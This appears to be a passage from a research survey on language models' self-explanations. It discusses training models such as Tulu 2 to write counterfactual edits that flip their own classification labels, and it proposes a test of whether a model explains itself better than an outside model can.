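| | Tweets | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, before | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Tulu 2 13B, before | 30% | 24% | 5% |
| Tulu 2 13B, after | 60% | 19% | 42% |

Training helped in five of the six cases, and training on the correct labels alone did not produce similar gains. The flip rates are still low, partly because a single word often can't change the label. On tweets, even the constructed examples flipped the label only 33% of the time for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one.

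Some of the gains may come from changes to the classifier. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but the smaller model's accuracy on AG News fell from 75% to 63% after this training, and the larger model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 81% to 70%. The flip rate after training is therefore that of a new classifier, whose labels may be easier or harder to change. The larger model's gain on AG News is the most convincing, because its accuracy stayed at about 82%.

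The improvement in counterfactuals did not carry over well to tasks the model hadn't trained on. When the model could change any number of words in a tweet, the larger version's flip rate rose from 35% to 50%, but the smaller version's fell from 25% to 23%.

Training a model to name the word most important to its classification generalized better. After this training on tweets, removing the named word changed the label more often, by 7 percentage points on SNLI and 4 on AG News. The training also improved the model's counterfactuals for tweets, although the model had not been trained to write them. This suggests that the model learned something about which words affect its classifications, as well as the answer format.

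*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a more direct kind of training, in which a model answers yes or no to a claim about how a change to the input would affect its behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that such predictions have little use in themselves, because one can change the input and run the model instead. They therefore also train models on open-ended explanations, which could point to a cause the reader hadn't thought of.

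### Explaining a separate classifier

The results for FIZLE's two prompts showed that small edits and successful ones also conflict when the classifier is a different model from the editor. In both settings, the remedy is to check the edited text with the classifier. The warning about human-like reasons applies even more strongly to a separate classifier, which may have learned from much less text than the editor and may rely on cruder patterns.

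The effect of model size may not carry over to a fixed BERT classifier, because a larger language model then improves only the editing. In the *iFlip* experiments against BERT, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 flipped fewer AG News labels with a single prompt than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, although these models come from different families. Conversation history is not a problem with BERT, which labels each text separately, but it is a problem if the classifier is a chat model that has earlier messages in its context.

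Doi's training method could be adapted to BERT because it needs only the classifier's probabilities. One could measure which words influence BERT's predictions, build training examples from them, and train a language model to make edits that change those predictions. The resulting model would be a fine-tuned editor like MICE's, and it would need new training for each classifier.

None of these experiments appears to test whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself. To find out, one could take two models $A$ and $B$ with similar editing skills, have both edit the same texts to change $A$'s labels, and compute

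$$\text{FR}(A\text{ edits for }A)-\text{FR}(B\text{ edits for }A)$$

with edits of equal size. A clearly positive difference would suggest that $A$ uses information about itself that $B$ lacks. If the difference were close to zero, $A$'s explanation of its own label would be no better informed than an outsider's.
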